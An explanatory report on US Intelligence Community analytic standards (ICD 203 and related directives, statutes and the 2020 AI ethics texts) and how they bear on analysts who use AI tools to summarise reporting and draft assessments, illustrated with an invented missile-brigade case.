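# US intelligence analytic standards, AI ethics guidance and the analyst's judgment

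## Background: who writes intelligence assessments and which rules bind them

American intelligence analysts write under binding standards that govern how they cite sources, separate evidence from opinion and word uncertainty. The standards apply across the Intelligence Community (IC), the 18 US government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets policy for all 18. ODNI issued its first analytic standards in 2007 and the core of the present text in 2015, before language models could draft usable text. Since 2020 it has published a separate series of documents on artificial intelligence (AI). An analyst who uses AI to find or summarise material, or to draft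 part of an assessment, has to consider both the analytic standards and the AI documents.

### The analytic product and how it gets made

An analytic product is a written or visual assessment that an intelligence agency sends to its customers, the intelligence community's word for readers. Some products are a single page for the President's Daily Brief, the classified digest that the president receives. Others are long, such as a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the whole intelligence community's view on one question. A raw report passes on what an informant said, an antenna picked up or a satellite photographed. An analytic product draws on many raw reports to answer a question that none of them settles, but it does not recommend policy.

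The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* requires the Director to ensure that national intelligence reaches its main readers, who are the president, the heads of departments and agencies, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, senior military commanders and Congress. Most of them will never read the underlying reports, so they rely almost entirely on the assessment's wording.

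An intelligence assessment starts with collectors, who file reports, and specialists, who translate, transcribe or mark up the incoming material. The analyst searches this material, decides what to trust and writes a draft. A supervisor and colleagues review it. Analysts at other agencies who cover the same subject then comment or register disagreement, a step known as coordination. A senior reviewer approves the text, and the agency disseminates it.

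Some products are evaluated after they are issued. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023), the US defence department's internal watchdog, found that the Army, Marine Corps and Navy intelligence centres it examined all ran "tradecraft evaluation boards", panels that score finished products against the standards. US Cyber Command also ran them, though no rule required it to. All four had changed parts of their standards programmes because of the pandemic. ODNI also evaluates hundreds of products from across the IC and reports the results to Congress each year. These checks can improve later products, but they come too late to help a reader who has already acted on a bad one.

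### Why the standards exist

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's key judgments overstated the underlying intelligence reporting or were not supported by it. The committee also faulted the intelligence community for not explaining to policymakers how uncertain the judgments were.

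That same month the commission on the September 11 attacks published its own findings. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recounts that those findings led to the creation of ODNI. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. The act required the new Director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished products are timely, objective, free of political considerations and based on all available sources, and that they "employ the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Tradecraft here means how an analyst handles sources, assumptions and doubt. ODNI spelled out nine tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

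### Which text outranks which

Statutes rank highest, and no Director can waive them. Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) rank next. These are binding policy documents that the Director issues to the whole IC, and they include ICD 203, ICD 206 (on how products must cite and describe their sources) and ICD 505 (on AI).

An Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) is more detailed than the directives and the policy guidance issued under them, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards* (2009) makes it subordinate to both. The procedure for issuing one is fairly light. One accountable official drafts the text, agencies normally get ten business days to comment, ODNI's policy office and lawyers concur, and the official signs. ICS 206-01, which implements ICD 206, is one such standard. It covers public and commercial information, and Federal News Network, a news outlet for US government staff,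 reported that the standard's citation rules also apply to AI-powered services.

The two AI ethics texts of 2020 are the Principles, which are six short commitments, and the Framework, a guide made up largely of questions for people who buy, build or use AI. Neither is a directive or a standard, so both fall outside this hierarchy of rules. If either conflicted with ICD 203, the analyst would have to follow ICD 203.

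### The statute that props up the ethics texts

Congress complicated this order in December 2022 with 50 U.S.C. 3334m, *Additional responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for artificial intelligence policies, standards*. It requires the Director to set policies on how the IC acquires, develops and uses AI. Those policies must be consistent with the principles in the 2020 Principles and Framework "or any successor guidance". The guidance therefore limits the policies the Director may set, even though it does not bind analysts directly.

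The duty in section 3334m falls only on the Director, who would breach it by issuing an AI policy at odds with the 2020 Framework. An analyst who ignores the Framework does not breach the section. The words "or any successor guidance" let ODNI replace the 2020 texts without returning to Congress, and the section sets no minimum content for a replacement.

A 2023 amendment gave the Director one year, until 22 December 2024, to produce policies that included a shared AI vocabulary, minimum guidelines for monitoring, auditing and retiring models, and documentation rules for tools bought from outside. The Director must review these policies every year. ICD 505 is dated 17 January 2025, twenty-six days after the deadline.

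Congress reopened the section on 18 December 2025, in the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The changes that matter most for analysts are these:

- The Director's AI policies must apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems. A commercial chatbot does not escape the rules because a vendor built it for everyone.
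- The IC's Chief AI Officer, or another officer whom the Director picks, must set standards for testing models in proportion to risk. The act names machine translation, object detection and object recognition as common uses that the standards must cover. Summarising and drafting do not appear by name, though the list is open-ended.
- Each agency must have its own Chief AI Officer, and must track how well its AI performs, including its efficacy, safety and transparency.

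A separate clause adds that the new provisions do not authorise officials to make a vendor alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

The testing provision assigns work to a Chief AI Officer for the whole IC, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that no statute establishes the post and that it was unclear whether anyone held it. The Director can assign the testing standards to someone else. The same section also makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for setting standards for secure places to test models before purchase, but it doesn't name a substitute for that task.

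Even as amended, section 3334m regulates models and the offices that buy, test and retire them, but contains no rule about what an analyst must write.

### What Congress may add for fiscal 2027

Two bills would change that to different degrees. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and the two chambers still had to agree on one text.

Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would write analytic standards closely modelled on ICD 203 into the National Security Act of 1947. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says the section "codifies" the directive. A Director of National Intelligence can currently rewrite ICD 203, but under the bill Directors and agency heads could add to the standards and not contradict them. Products that combine several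 types of intelligence would also need a section explaining their tradecraft, including sources, uncertainty and alternatives. The bill exempts products under 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief.

Section 603 does not mention AI. The bill covers AI in a separate title, most of which concerds security, procurement and reports to Congress. Two provisions in that title could affect what appears in an analyst's assessment. Section 703 would have the Chief AI Officers examine whether the IC should identify intelligence that an AI system generated or materially modified, and how to keep that identification attached as the information circulates. The study might not lead to a rule. Section 706 would impose a requirement, but only for AI outputs used to develop intelligence that could inform lethal targeting. The Director would have 60 days to require labels on those outputs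 showing that AI was used, which system, for what task, and whom to ask about it.

The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* describes the labelling amendment as covering "all outputs from an AI system". The bill's text is narrower and would not require a label on an economic assessment with no bearing on targeting. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) announced in May that it had approved the bill by 14 votes to 3.

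The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July. According to Federal News Network, the bill would write the IC's Chief AI Officer position into law and "significantly" raise funding for access to frontier AI models, the most capable ones.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Date | Document | Rank | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act | Statute | In force |
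| 2 January 2015 | ICD 203, analytic standards (first issued 2007, with later technical amendments) | Directive | No sign of withdrawal |
| 22 January 2015 | ICD 206, sourcing | Directive | No sign of withdrawal |
| July 2020 | 2020 Principles and 2020 Framework | Ethics guidance | Section 3334m still refers to both |
| December 2022 | 50 U.S.C. 3334m | Statute | In force, as amended in December 2023 and December 2025 |
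| 2 December 2024 | ICS 206-01, citing public and commercial information | Standard | No sign of withdrawal |
| 17 January 2025 | ICD 505, AI | Directive | No sign of withdrawal |

"No sign of withdrawal" is a deliberately weaker claim than "in force", because the available sources don't confirm that the documents in the table still apply. ODNI has archived the website that carried its list of directives. The archived page, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still lists ICD 203, ICD 206 with its standard, and ICD 505. It also carries a notice that IC policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction", but the page is no longer updated, so it can't show the outcome of that review. An outside list, the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, records that ODNI withdrew its directives on diversity and on gender identity in January 2025,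 but marks none of the documents in the table as withdrawn.

There is better evidence that ICD 203 is still in force. The Senate bill of May 2026 would have analysts use the likelihood terms "defined in Intelligence Community Directive 203", which would make little sense if the directive had lapsed. There is similar evidence for the 2020 texts, since Congress left the reference to them in place when it amended section 3334m in December 2025. ICS 206-01 and ICD 505 are probably still binding too, but the evidence for them is mainly the two lists, and an unannounced change is possible.

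The technical amendments to ICD 203 do not change its core. One amendment requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training on the standards (ODNI, *Analytic Standards*, 2015, as amended).

The Director has also changed since ICD 505 was issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Jay Clayton now holds the post, and in October 2026 he took over the White House's AI portfolio as well (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The official who can rewrite the IC's AI directive therefore also helps set national AI policy.

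### Where AI enters the work

Agencies mostly describe AI as a way to cope with the volume of data. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* (Bennet, 2026) covers similar plans in the Army, the Air Force and the DIA, where intelligence leaders want automation to turn a growing stock of data into something front-line units can use. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes the CIA, NSA and DIA as reorganising to adopt the technology quickly. The CIA has even produced a machine-written report. Much of this evidence comes from officials talking about their own programmes, so it is a better guide to the agencies' direction than to their results. It does show clearly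 enough that AI has moved from sorting incoming material towards writing the text that readers see.

In an invented but ordinary case, an analyst must judge whether a foreign missile brigade has left its garrison. An image detector, a program trained to find particular objects in pictures, has flagged launchers in satellite imagery. A language model has summarised 40 reports about the brigade and drafted one sentence for the assessment: "The brigade has probably deployed."

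The detector did work that an imagery specialist used to do before the analyst saw anything, while the language model took over part of the analyst's own job, the reading and the first draft. The rules cover the two tools unevenly. Section 3334m expressly requires testing standards for some uses, including object detection but not summarising 40 reports. ICD 203 applies to the drafted sentence whether a person or a model wrote it, because the sentence is going into an analytic product. The Senate's labelling rule would very likely apply too if it became law, because the location of missile launchers is the kind of intelligence that targeting staff want.

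The sentence looks finished, which is part of the difficulty. The analyst asked whether the brigade had left its garrison. The draft covers a slightly different question, because launchers can leave for an exercise or repairs without the brigade having deployed. The model also produced the word "probably", to which ICD 203 attaches a numerical range, before anyone had weighed the evidence.

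## What ICD 203 counts as an analyst's judgment

ICD 203 defines judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". The definition does not require a human to draw the conclusion. The rest of the directive refers throughout to analysts and their reasoning and does not mention AI. So it isn't obvious whether "The brigade has probably deployed" was already a judgment when the language model drafted it, or became one only when the analyst accepted it.

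### The five standards and the nine beneath them

The first four of ODNI's five analytic standards match the 2004 act's requirements: objectivity, independence from political considerations, timeliness and the use of all available sources. The fifth requires products to follow the nine tradecraft standards. To meet the objectivity standard, analysts must be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning", use techniques that expose bias, consider contrary information and watch for the influence of existing judgments.

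The nine tradecraft standards cover:

1. the quality and credibility of sources, data and methodologies
2. the uncertainty of major judgments
3. the separation of intelligence information from analysts' assumptions and judgments
4. analysis of alternatives
5. relevance to customers, and implications
6. clear and logical argument
7. change or consistency in judgments over time
8. accuracy
9. visual information, where it helps

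ICD 203 sets detailed rules for describing sources and expressing uncertainty, including a fixed table of likelihood terms. Its standards for reasoning require analysts to distinguish intelligence information from their assumptions and judgments, consider alternatives, argue logically, explain changes in their judgments, and make accurate assessments.

Every product "shall be consistent" with the standards, but most of the detail under each standard uses "should". Analysts may adapt the standards to a product's purpose, deadline and readers. A one-paragraph warning about the missile brigade would not need to cover alternatives as fully as a National Intelligence Estimate would.

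### Sorting a model's output

Under the separation standard, a product should clearly distinguish statements that convey underlying intelligence information from statements that convey assumptions or judgments. The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". A product should state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it or when it fills a key gap in the information, and should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. The directive does not define "underlying intelligence information".

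The standard applies to statements, so the model's summary of 40 reports has no single classification. Suppose one sentence in it reads, "A source saw launchers on the road north of the garrison." That sentence conveys information, provided the report contains it. Suppose the next reads, "Reporting consistently points to a deployment." The model drew that conclusion from several reports, and no single report contains it, so the sentence has the form of a judgment even though it appears in a summary.

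*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a paper by a US government analyst for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a similar case. A surveillance team reports that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. If an AI tool condenses this to "drove evasively", it has replaced three observations with an interpretation. The interpretation may well be right, but the analyst needs the observations to check it.

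Omissions are harder to classify. Suppose that six of the 40 reports describe an annual exercise, and the model leaves them out of its summary. The omission itself is not an assumption under the directive's definition, because a missing sentence contains no supposition. But an analyst who relies on the summary without opening the reports is assuming that nothing the model left out would change the conclusion. The argument depends on that assumption, so by the directive's test the product should state it. The assumption is easy to miss because a fluent summary doesn't show that the six reports were left out.

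Leaving out the exercise reports would also breach other standards, under which products should acknowledge significant contrary information and analysis should draw on all relevant information available. Both duties apply in full even when a tool did the reading.

Under the directive's definition alone, the model's drafted sentence is a judgment as soon as it exists, because it is a conclusion based on intelligence information. But the standard that contains the definition concerns "analysts' assumptions and judgments", so the directive can also be read as treating the sentence as only a proposal until an analyst adopts it.

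The second reading fits the rest of the text better. The accuracy standard, for example, requires that the customer receive the message "the analyst intended to send". An analyst who pastes in "probably" without weighing the evidence does not intend any particular message about likelihood. The definition also requires that the conclusion rest on analysis, and accepting a sentence because it looks reasonable barely counts as analysis.

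ICD 203 has no test for whether an analyst has adopted a model's judgment. One analyst might read all 40 reports, consider the exercise and conclude that the model was right, while another might read only the draft. Both could send the same sentence to the same reader, and an evaluator with only the finished product could not tell them apart.

### Alternatives, argument, change and accuracy

The standard on alternatives shows some of this difference because it requires analysts to do more than state a conclusion. They should identify plausible alternatives and assess them, including the assumptions behind each, its likelihood or its implications for US interests. They should also name indicators, which are observable developments that would make an alternative more or less likely. For the brigade, the alternatives include an exercise, repairs and a deliberate attempt to mislead satellites.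 If the launchers return within days, an exercise becomes more likely. A language model can produce such a list in seconds. The analyst still has to decide how much weight to give the exercise reports against the satellite images, and can't do that without knowing that the reports exist.

Under the directive, a clear argument puts its main message up front, supports its judgments with relevant information and coherent reasoning, and uses unambiguous language. The word "deployed" is ambiguous unless the analyst says what it covers. The product must also be internally consistent, which takes some care when a model drafts one paragraph and a person drafts another.

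The standard on change requires analysts to state whether a product's major judgments differ from those in earlier published analysis. If they do, the analysts should explain, without boilerplate, how "new information or different reasoning" led to the change. Suppose that last month's product placed the brigade in its garrison, and that the agency has since replaced its language model. If the new model produces a different conclusion from the same reports, the analyst has no new information to cite. Saying only that the new model's draft was different would not meet the standard, and the analyst could cite different reasoning only after working out what it was.

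Under ICD 203's accuracy standard, analysts should make the most accurate judgment they can from the available information and known gaps. They should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. They should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that the judgment can later be checked against events. An AI model could fail this standard through caution as well as carelessness, for example by drafting an assessment that avoids error by listing every possibility and committing to none.

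### Who checks

The head of each agency must ensure that the agency applies the standards properly to its products. This includes running an internal review programme, reporting on it every year, naming a person or office to handle analysts' concerns and ensuring analysts receive annual training. At ODNI, the Deputy Director for Mission Integration runs the IC-wide evaluations, distributes the rating criteria and oversees the agencies' own programmes. The directive sets no minimum number of products to review and no penalty for an analyst who breaches a standard.

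Intelligence organisations have sometimes failed to meet even these duties. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that new analysts at the Army, Marine Corps and Navy centres and at Cyber Command did not receive ICD 203 training during the pandemic. Cyber Command also lacked an internal review programme for a time, though it planned to restore its evaluation board.

Analysts can also complain to the ODNI Analytic Ombuds, a senior official who advises the Director on objectivity, counsels analysts, arbitrates and can open inquiries into poor tradecraft, bias or political pressure. Analysts outside ODNI must normally exhaust their own agency's procedures first, unless they believe those procedures would not keep the complaint confidential. An analyst whose manager insisted on a model's wording over the analyst's own assessment could probably complain to the ombuds, because the ombuds's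 remit covers "real or perceived problems of analytic tradecraft".

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law described an earlier arrangement in which the chief of ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group also served as ombuds. That group wrote the scale for grading products, so the same official was responsible for grading and for hearing complaints. Under the current text, the ombuds may hold no other ODNI post and reports directly to the Deputy Director for Mission Integration.

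This amendment probably dates from 21 December 2022, the date McMahon gives. The published copy dates it 21 January 2022, which can't be right because the amendment cites a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022. The amendment that added annual training is undated in the published copy, but it refers to the directive "as amended", which suggests that it came after the ombuds change.

Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that these checks are weakest where pressure comes from the top. Curlee, a former CIA analyst and National Security Council staffer, points out that ICD 203 binds analysts but not the leaders who might bury their work. The ombuds reports up a chain of command that may be the source of the pressure. Curlee wants Congress to put the standards in statute and give the ombuds an inspector general's protections, with a direct line to the oversight committees.

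Leaders have also used the standards as grounds for withdrawing analysis. The CIA's director retracted 19 finished products, claiming that they failed to meet objectivity standards. Curlee says the claim came with no evidence. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on its August 2025 reorganisation says that the Director's team reviewed a draft of the Global Trends report, a long-range forecast, and found that it violated tradecraft standards. ODNI then abolished the group that had produced it. ICD 203 contains no procedure for retracting a product, so leaders don't have to put their reasons or the dissents on record.

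### The offices after two rounds of cuts

The 2025 reorganisation aimed to cut ODNI by nearly half. It moved core functions of three specialist centres into Mission Integration and the National Intelligence Council, the body that writes assessments for the whole IC. The office in charge of enforcing ICD 203 therefore took on more work while ODNI as a whole shrank. The fact sheet doesn't mention the ombuds or the evaluation programme.

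A second round followed in June 2026, under the acting Director Bill Pulte. CBS News reported that ODNI had fired six staff and sent 45 back to their home agencies (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). A deputy director was among those who left, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). By July, about 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council or been removed from it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

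Palmer (2026) recounts in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that Jay Clayton, who took over as DNI in August, has reversed some of his predecessors' changes. ODNI's head of analysis, Trent Maul, has gained powers, according to Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026). But a month later, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) described the CIA as reluctant to lend staff to the council, which relies on analysts from other agencies.

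It is unclear whether ODNI still evaluates as many products as it did before the cuts. The duties in ICD 203 have not changed, but evaluation is labour-intensive, and research on how well it works suggests that having fewer evaluators would do real damage.

### Do trained raters agree?

ODNI's evaluators use a 26-page rating scale that does not appear to be public. According to van Gelder, who has studied it with a research group called the SWARM Project, raters score products on most of the standards as poor, fair, good or excellent, and add written comments. Two raters agree on an evaluation and a third checks it. For the accuracy standard, the labels are instead "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These describe how firmly a judgment is stated, not whether it turned out to be true, which a rater usually couldn't know at the time.

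*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people applying this scale give the same ratings. The researchers recruited 15 people who had postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, but had never used the scale. In a two-hour session, the participants practised on sample reports and settled differences of interpretation. Each then rated the same 64 reports alone over four working days. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems, each of which contained all the information needed to solve it. The researchers dropped the standard on explaining change because the problems had no earlier analysis to compare with.

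They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than from differences between raters.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | ICC | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good, just |
| 6 | 0.768 | Excellent |
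| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

A single rater's score is therefore mostly noise, even after training. Three raters are much more reliable, but the 95% confidence interval for their reliability is 0.416 to 0.800, so the true figure could be mediocre. Dropping the standard on visual information, which raters found especially hard to apply consistently, raised the three-rater figure to 0.759.

Averaging helps because one rater's quirks offset another's. If a single rater has reliability *r* and the raters' errors are independent, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.366 and *k* = 15, this gives about 0.90, which matches the result. The need for independent errors is the main reason for caution about using a language model as a grader. Fifteen runs of one model might agree almost perfectly because they make the same errors, and their agreement would then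 be poor evidence that the grade was right.

The study used novice raters and invented problems, which are less messy than real intelligence problems. Experienced evaluators might agree more, or the harder material might make them agree less. Under ODNI's procedure, raters also discuss their scores, while Marcoci and colleagues averaged independent scores.

Raters can also agree on a score that is wrong. Raters told the researchers that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One felt that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author had separated it badly. Another recalled a report that scored highly without addressing the question. Both complaints apply to machine drafts. A language model will readily produce a section headed "Assumptions", and a tired rater could give good marks to the draft about the brigade even though it answers a slightly different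 question from the one the analyst asked.

There is some evidence that the scale is valid, meaning that it measures quality. van Gelder reports that in a 2018 companion study, ratings from the scale broadly matched those that members of the research group reached by a different method. This is modest support, because the group treated its own members as the experts. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, are more sceptical. They argue that tradecraft norms are "only loosely grounded" in the science of judgment, and suggest, as a hypothesis to be tested, that some recommended practices may even make analysis worse. Whether or not they do, a product can satisfy every evaluator and still be wrong about the brigade.

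### Whether ICD 203 needs rewriting

McMahon argues that it does. His paper, published in June 2024, works out what a generative AI tool would have to do before an analyst could rely on it and still meet the standards on separation and alternatives. The tool would need to:

- cite its source documents, so that an analyst can retrace the result
- mark which words come directly from a source
- separate facts from characterisations, and give the basis for each characterisation
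- keep its assumptions consistent, and revise them when new information arrives
- explain why each alternative is weaker than the main judgment.

He wrote these criteria for an experiment but reports no results. They are sensible, but a tool could meet all five and still leave out the six exercise reports. Citations let an analyst check what is in a summary, but someone has to go back to the full set of reports, or at least a sample of them, to find what is missing.

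McMahon worries more about whether analysts' judgments remain their own. He cites experiments in which some office workers did better with AI, while others grew over-reliant on it and accepted its output in place of their own judgment. He would therefore add a paragraph to the objectivity standard requiring analysts who use generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment", to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence, and to follow the 2020 Framework and their agency's AI policies. He also recommends AI training across the IC, a standing working group on AI and the standards, and an exercise in which two expert committees imagine how AI tools might contribute to an intelligence failure.

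The case for leaving the directive's text alone is that its standards govern what goes into a product, whatever tools produced it. McMahon himself concedes much of this. Analysts were already using databases and data analysis when ODNI drafted the directive. The word "methodologies" in the sourcing standard is broad enough to cover a note about an AI tool's role, and the duty to watch for the influence of existing judgments extends naturally to a model's suggestions. Agencies may also write supplementary standards. The current general wording has lasted since 2015, and naming generative AI would mean revising the directive whenever the tools changed.

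6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, publicly called updating analytic tradecraft to incorporate AI a priority. She left in June 2026, and the published version of ICD 203 still does not mention AI.

The neutral reading is mostly right about the product, since much of McMahon's paragraph repeats existing duties to set out evidence, reasoning and uncertainty. Two parts would be new. The reference to the 2020 Framework would bring that guidance into a binding directive, which is a bigger change than it looks. The requirement that analysts be able to explain their judgments would apply to the analyst as well as the product. A reviewer could ask the analyst why an exercise was less likely than a deployment, and an analyst who had read only the draft would struggle to answer.

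Even that would not reliably catch an omission, because the analyst could give a fluent, honest account of everything in the summary and never learn about the other six reports. A narrower rule would address this more directly by requiring analysts to state in the product, as an assumption, when nobody has read the material behind a machine summary. ICD 203 arguably requires this already whenever a judgment depends on the summary. An agency could make the requirement explicit in a supplementary standard without waiting for the Director to amend the directive.

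## What the 2020 ethics principles and framework ask about human judgment

ICD 203 has no test for whether an analyst has adopted a model's conclusion or merely passed it on. The two AI ethics texts that ODNI released in July 2020 come closer to providing one because both deal directly with how people and machines should share the work. The Principles cover this in one sentence, while the Framework has a section of seven entries on it, nearly all of them questions with no single right answer.

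### The six principles

In the Principles, the Intelligence Community commits itself to:

1. respecting the law and acting with integrity, which includes respect for human dignity, rights and freedoms
2. being transparent and accountable, with ways to identify who is responsible for the use of AI and its outcomes
3. being objective and equitable, by taking active steps to find and reduce bias
4. keeping the development and use of AI human-centred
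5. making AI secure and resilient, so that it works reliably and adversaries have little chance to influence it
6. drawing on science and technology from inside and outside the IC.

The fourth principle commits agencies to "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment" when they use AI, especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. The word "especially" means that the principle requires human judgment in every case, and more of it when those rights or liberties are at stake.

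Most analytic work belongs to the ordinary cases, because analysts mainly write about foreign governments, armies and economies, and their products don't order anyone to act. Even a strike on the missile brigade would probably fall outside the special case, since foreign soldiers abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution. The special case could apply to the espionage suspect in McMahon's example. If that person was driving through an American city, the machine's phrase "drove evasively" might help to justify a search or an arrest.

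The principle does not define how much tempering is enough in ordinary cases. An analyst who thinks hard about the draft and keeps the word "probably" may have applied as much judgment as one who changes it. This vagueness is partly deliberate, since the Principles describe themselves as "general norms" that do not supersede law or policy.

### The ten parts of the Framework

The Intelligence Community (2020) published the Framework to help staff apply the Principles. It is for people who "procure, design, build, use, protect, consume, and manage" AI, so it covers analysts as well as engineers. It has 57 bullet points under ten headings, and many of the bullet points contain several questions.

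| Part | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the task needs AI at all, who benefits, who is at risk, and what false positives and false negatives would cost |
| Law and policy | Which authorities, contracts and privacy rules govern the data and the model |
| Human judgment and accountability | Where a person must take part, who answers for the AI and what that person must know |
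| Undesired bias | How complete and representative the data are, and how much bias is acceptable |
| Testing | What performance the purpose demands, how secure the system is, and what a vendor must disclose |
| Versions | Which version produced which output, and whether conditions have drifted away from the training data |
| Documentation | What the AI is for, what it is not for, and how to validate it |
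| Transparency | How far people can explain, mark and verify the outputs |
| Periodic review | How often to check the AI, who checks it and how much loss of performance is acceptable |
| Stewardship | Who maintains and updates the AI, and who can stop its use |

According to its introduction, the guide is "not a checklist" and some of its concepts may not apply in every case. Its wording is firmest about the AI systems themselves. Agencies must test every system for accuracy before deploying it and make clear beforehand who will maintain, monitor, update and retire it.

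The Framework asks whether auditors and "consumers of the AI's outputs" will be able to tell which version of the AI was in use at any given time. This question helps analysts who must explain why a judgment changed after the agency replaced its language model.

### Where a person comes in

Under the Framework's heading on human judgment, assessed risk determines when a person gets involved and how deeply. The IC uses AI for everything from "basic business tasks to highly sensitive intelligence analysis", so a single level of supervision would be too much for some tools and too little for others. But the Framework has no scale for the risk and doesn't name who assesses it. This is awkward for general-purpose tools, whose risk depends on how people use them. A summary of 40 reports carries little risk when an analyst uses it to decide which to read first, and much more when the analyst reads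 it instead of the reports.

The framework's first question about human judgment is at what points, "if any", the decision process requires a human. Read alone, this question allows the answer "none". That answer may suit a program that sorts incoming imagery by date, but it can't suit an analytic product, because ICD 203 places its duties on analysts.

The same entry covers AI that could have significant consequences "such as" an action affecting constitutional rights or civil liberties. For such AI, an agency has to consider how it will ensure that an individual takes part in the decision and is accountable for it. The words "such as" make this category broader than the special case in the Principles. For example, a mistaken report that a missile brigade has deployed could push a government towards war, a significant consequence whether or not anyone's constitutional rights are involved.

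The Framework suggests involving a person at two points, before anyone uses the results in analysis and before the outputs go on to further uses. In the brigade case, an imagery specialist could check the launchers the detector identified before the analyst relies on them, and the analyst could compare the summary with the reports before the model drafts anything from it. Both kinds of error are much harder to spot for someone who checks only the finished sentence.

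Several questions concern the accountable human, the person who answers for an AI system or its use. Agencies should consider who this should be, what qualifications the role needs, how the role passes to someone else, and whether the person knows they hold it. For example, an agency could easily make a project manager accountable for a summarising tool while the manager and the analysts each assume that the other is checking its output. A separate question covers access controls and training for people who operate AI at each stage.

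The most useful question for an analyst is probably what the accountable human needs to know to judge the AI's reliability and accuracy. According to Federal News Network, Ben Huebner, then ODNI's civil liberties chief, told reporters in 2020 that this was the most critical part of deciding where and when to involve a person. He gave the example of a speech-to-text program. If developers trained it mostly on one region's dialect, it would be much less accurate on another, and anyone reading the transcript would need to know that.

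In the brigade example, the analyst would want to know how often the detector mistakes fuel trucks or decoys for launchers, and how often the language model leaves out reports that count against its conclusion. The agency may never have measured how often the model omits such reports. If so, the analyst's answer to the Framework's question is that they don't know enough to rely on the summary alone.

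The Framework includes a question about how an accountable human may introduce "cognitive biases and/or confirmation bias", although people often assume that adding a person makes an AI system safer. An analyst who already suspects a deployment may check a draft that supports that suspicion less carefully than one that doesn't. Someone who has vouched for a tool also has a reason to defend its output. The Framework proposes no remedy, but an analyst could write down a provisional judgment before opening the model's draft. That would also leave some evidence of whether the final judgment was the analyst's or the model's.

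The section's last question is whom to involve when a dispute about the AI or its outputs remains unresolved. The part on stewardship adds a useful test of whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to modify, limit or stop the AI. ICD 203 does not give the ODNI ombuds that authority.

### "Undesired bias" and a misquoted directive

The Intelligence Community builds some biases into its tools on purpose. It says it designs models and chooses datasets to screen out irrelevant information, focus on particular foreign targets and limit the collection and use of information about US persons (mainly American citizens and permanent residents). The Framework therefore concentrates on "undesired bias", meaning bias that could undermine analytic validity and reliability, harm individuals or affect civil liberties. The Framework advises agencies to consider where such bias might enter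 the data, what would happen if they left it alone, and how much accuracy they might lose by reducing it.

A filter that helps with one question can remove the evidence needed for another. Suppose someone sets up the summarising model to skip routine training notices because they clutter the results. That bias is deliberate and sensible, but when an analyst has to decide whether a brigade has deployed or gone on exercise, it removes the six reports that matter most. The Framework includes a question about how agencies will communicate undesired bias to "anyone who interacts with the AI and output data". A one-line note that the tool skips training notices could be enough to make the analyst check the reports.

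ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025) uses the term "unintended bias" instead. That term fits the example less well, since someone intended the filter. The directive leaves analytic bias to ICD 203.

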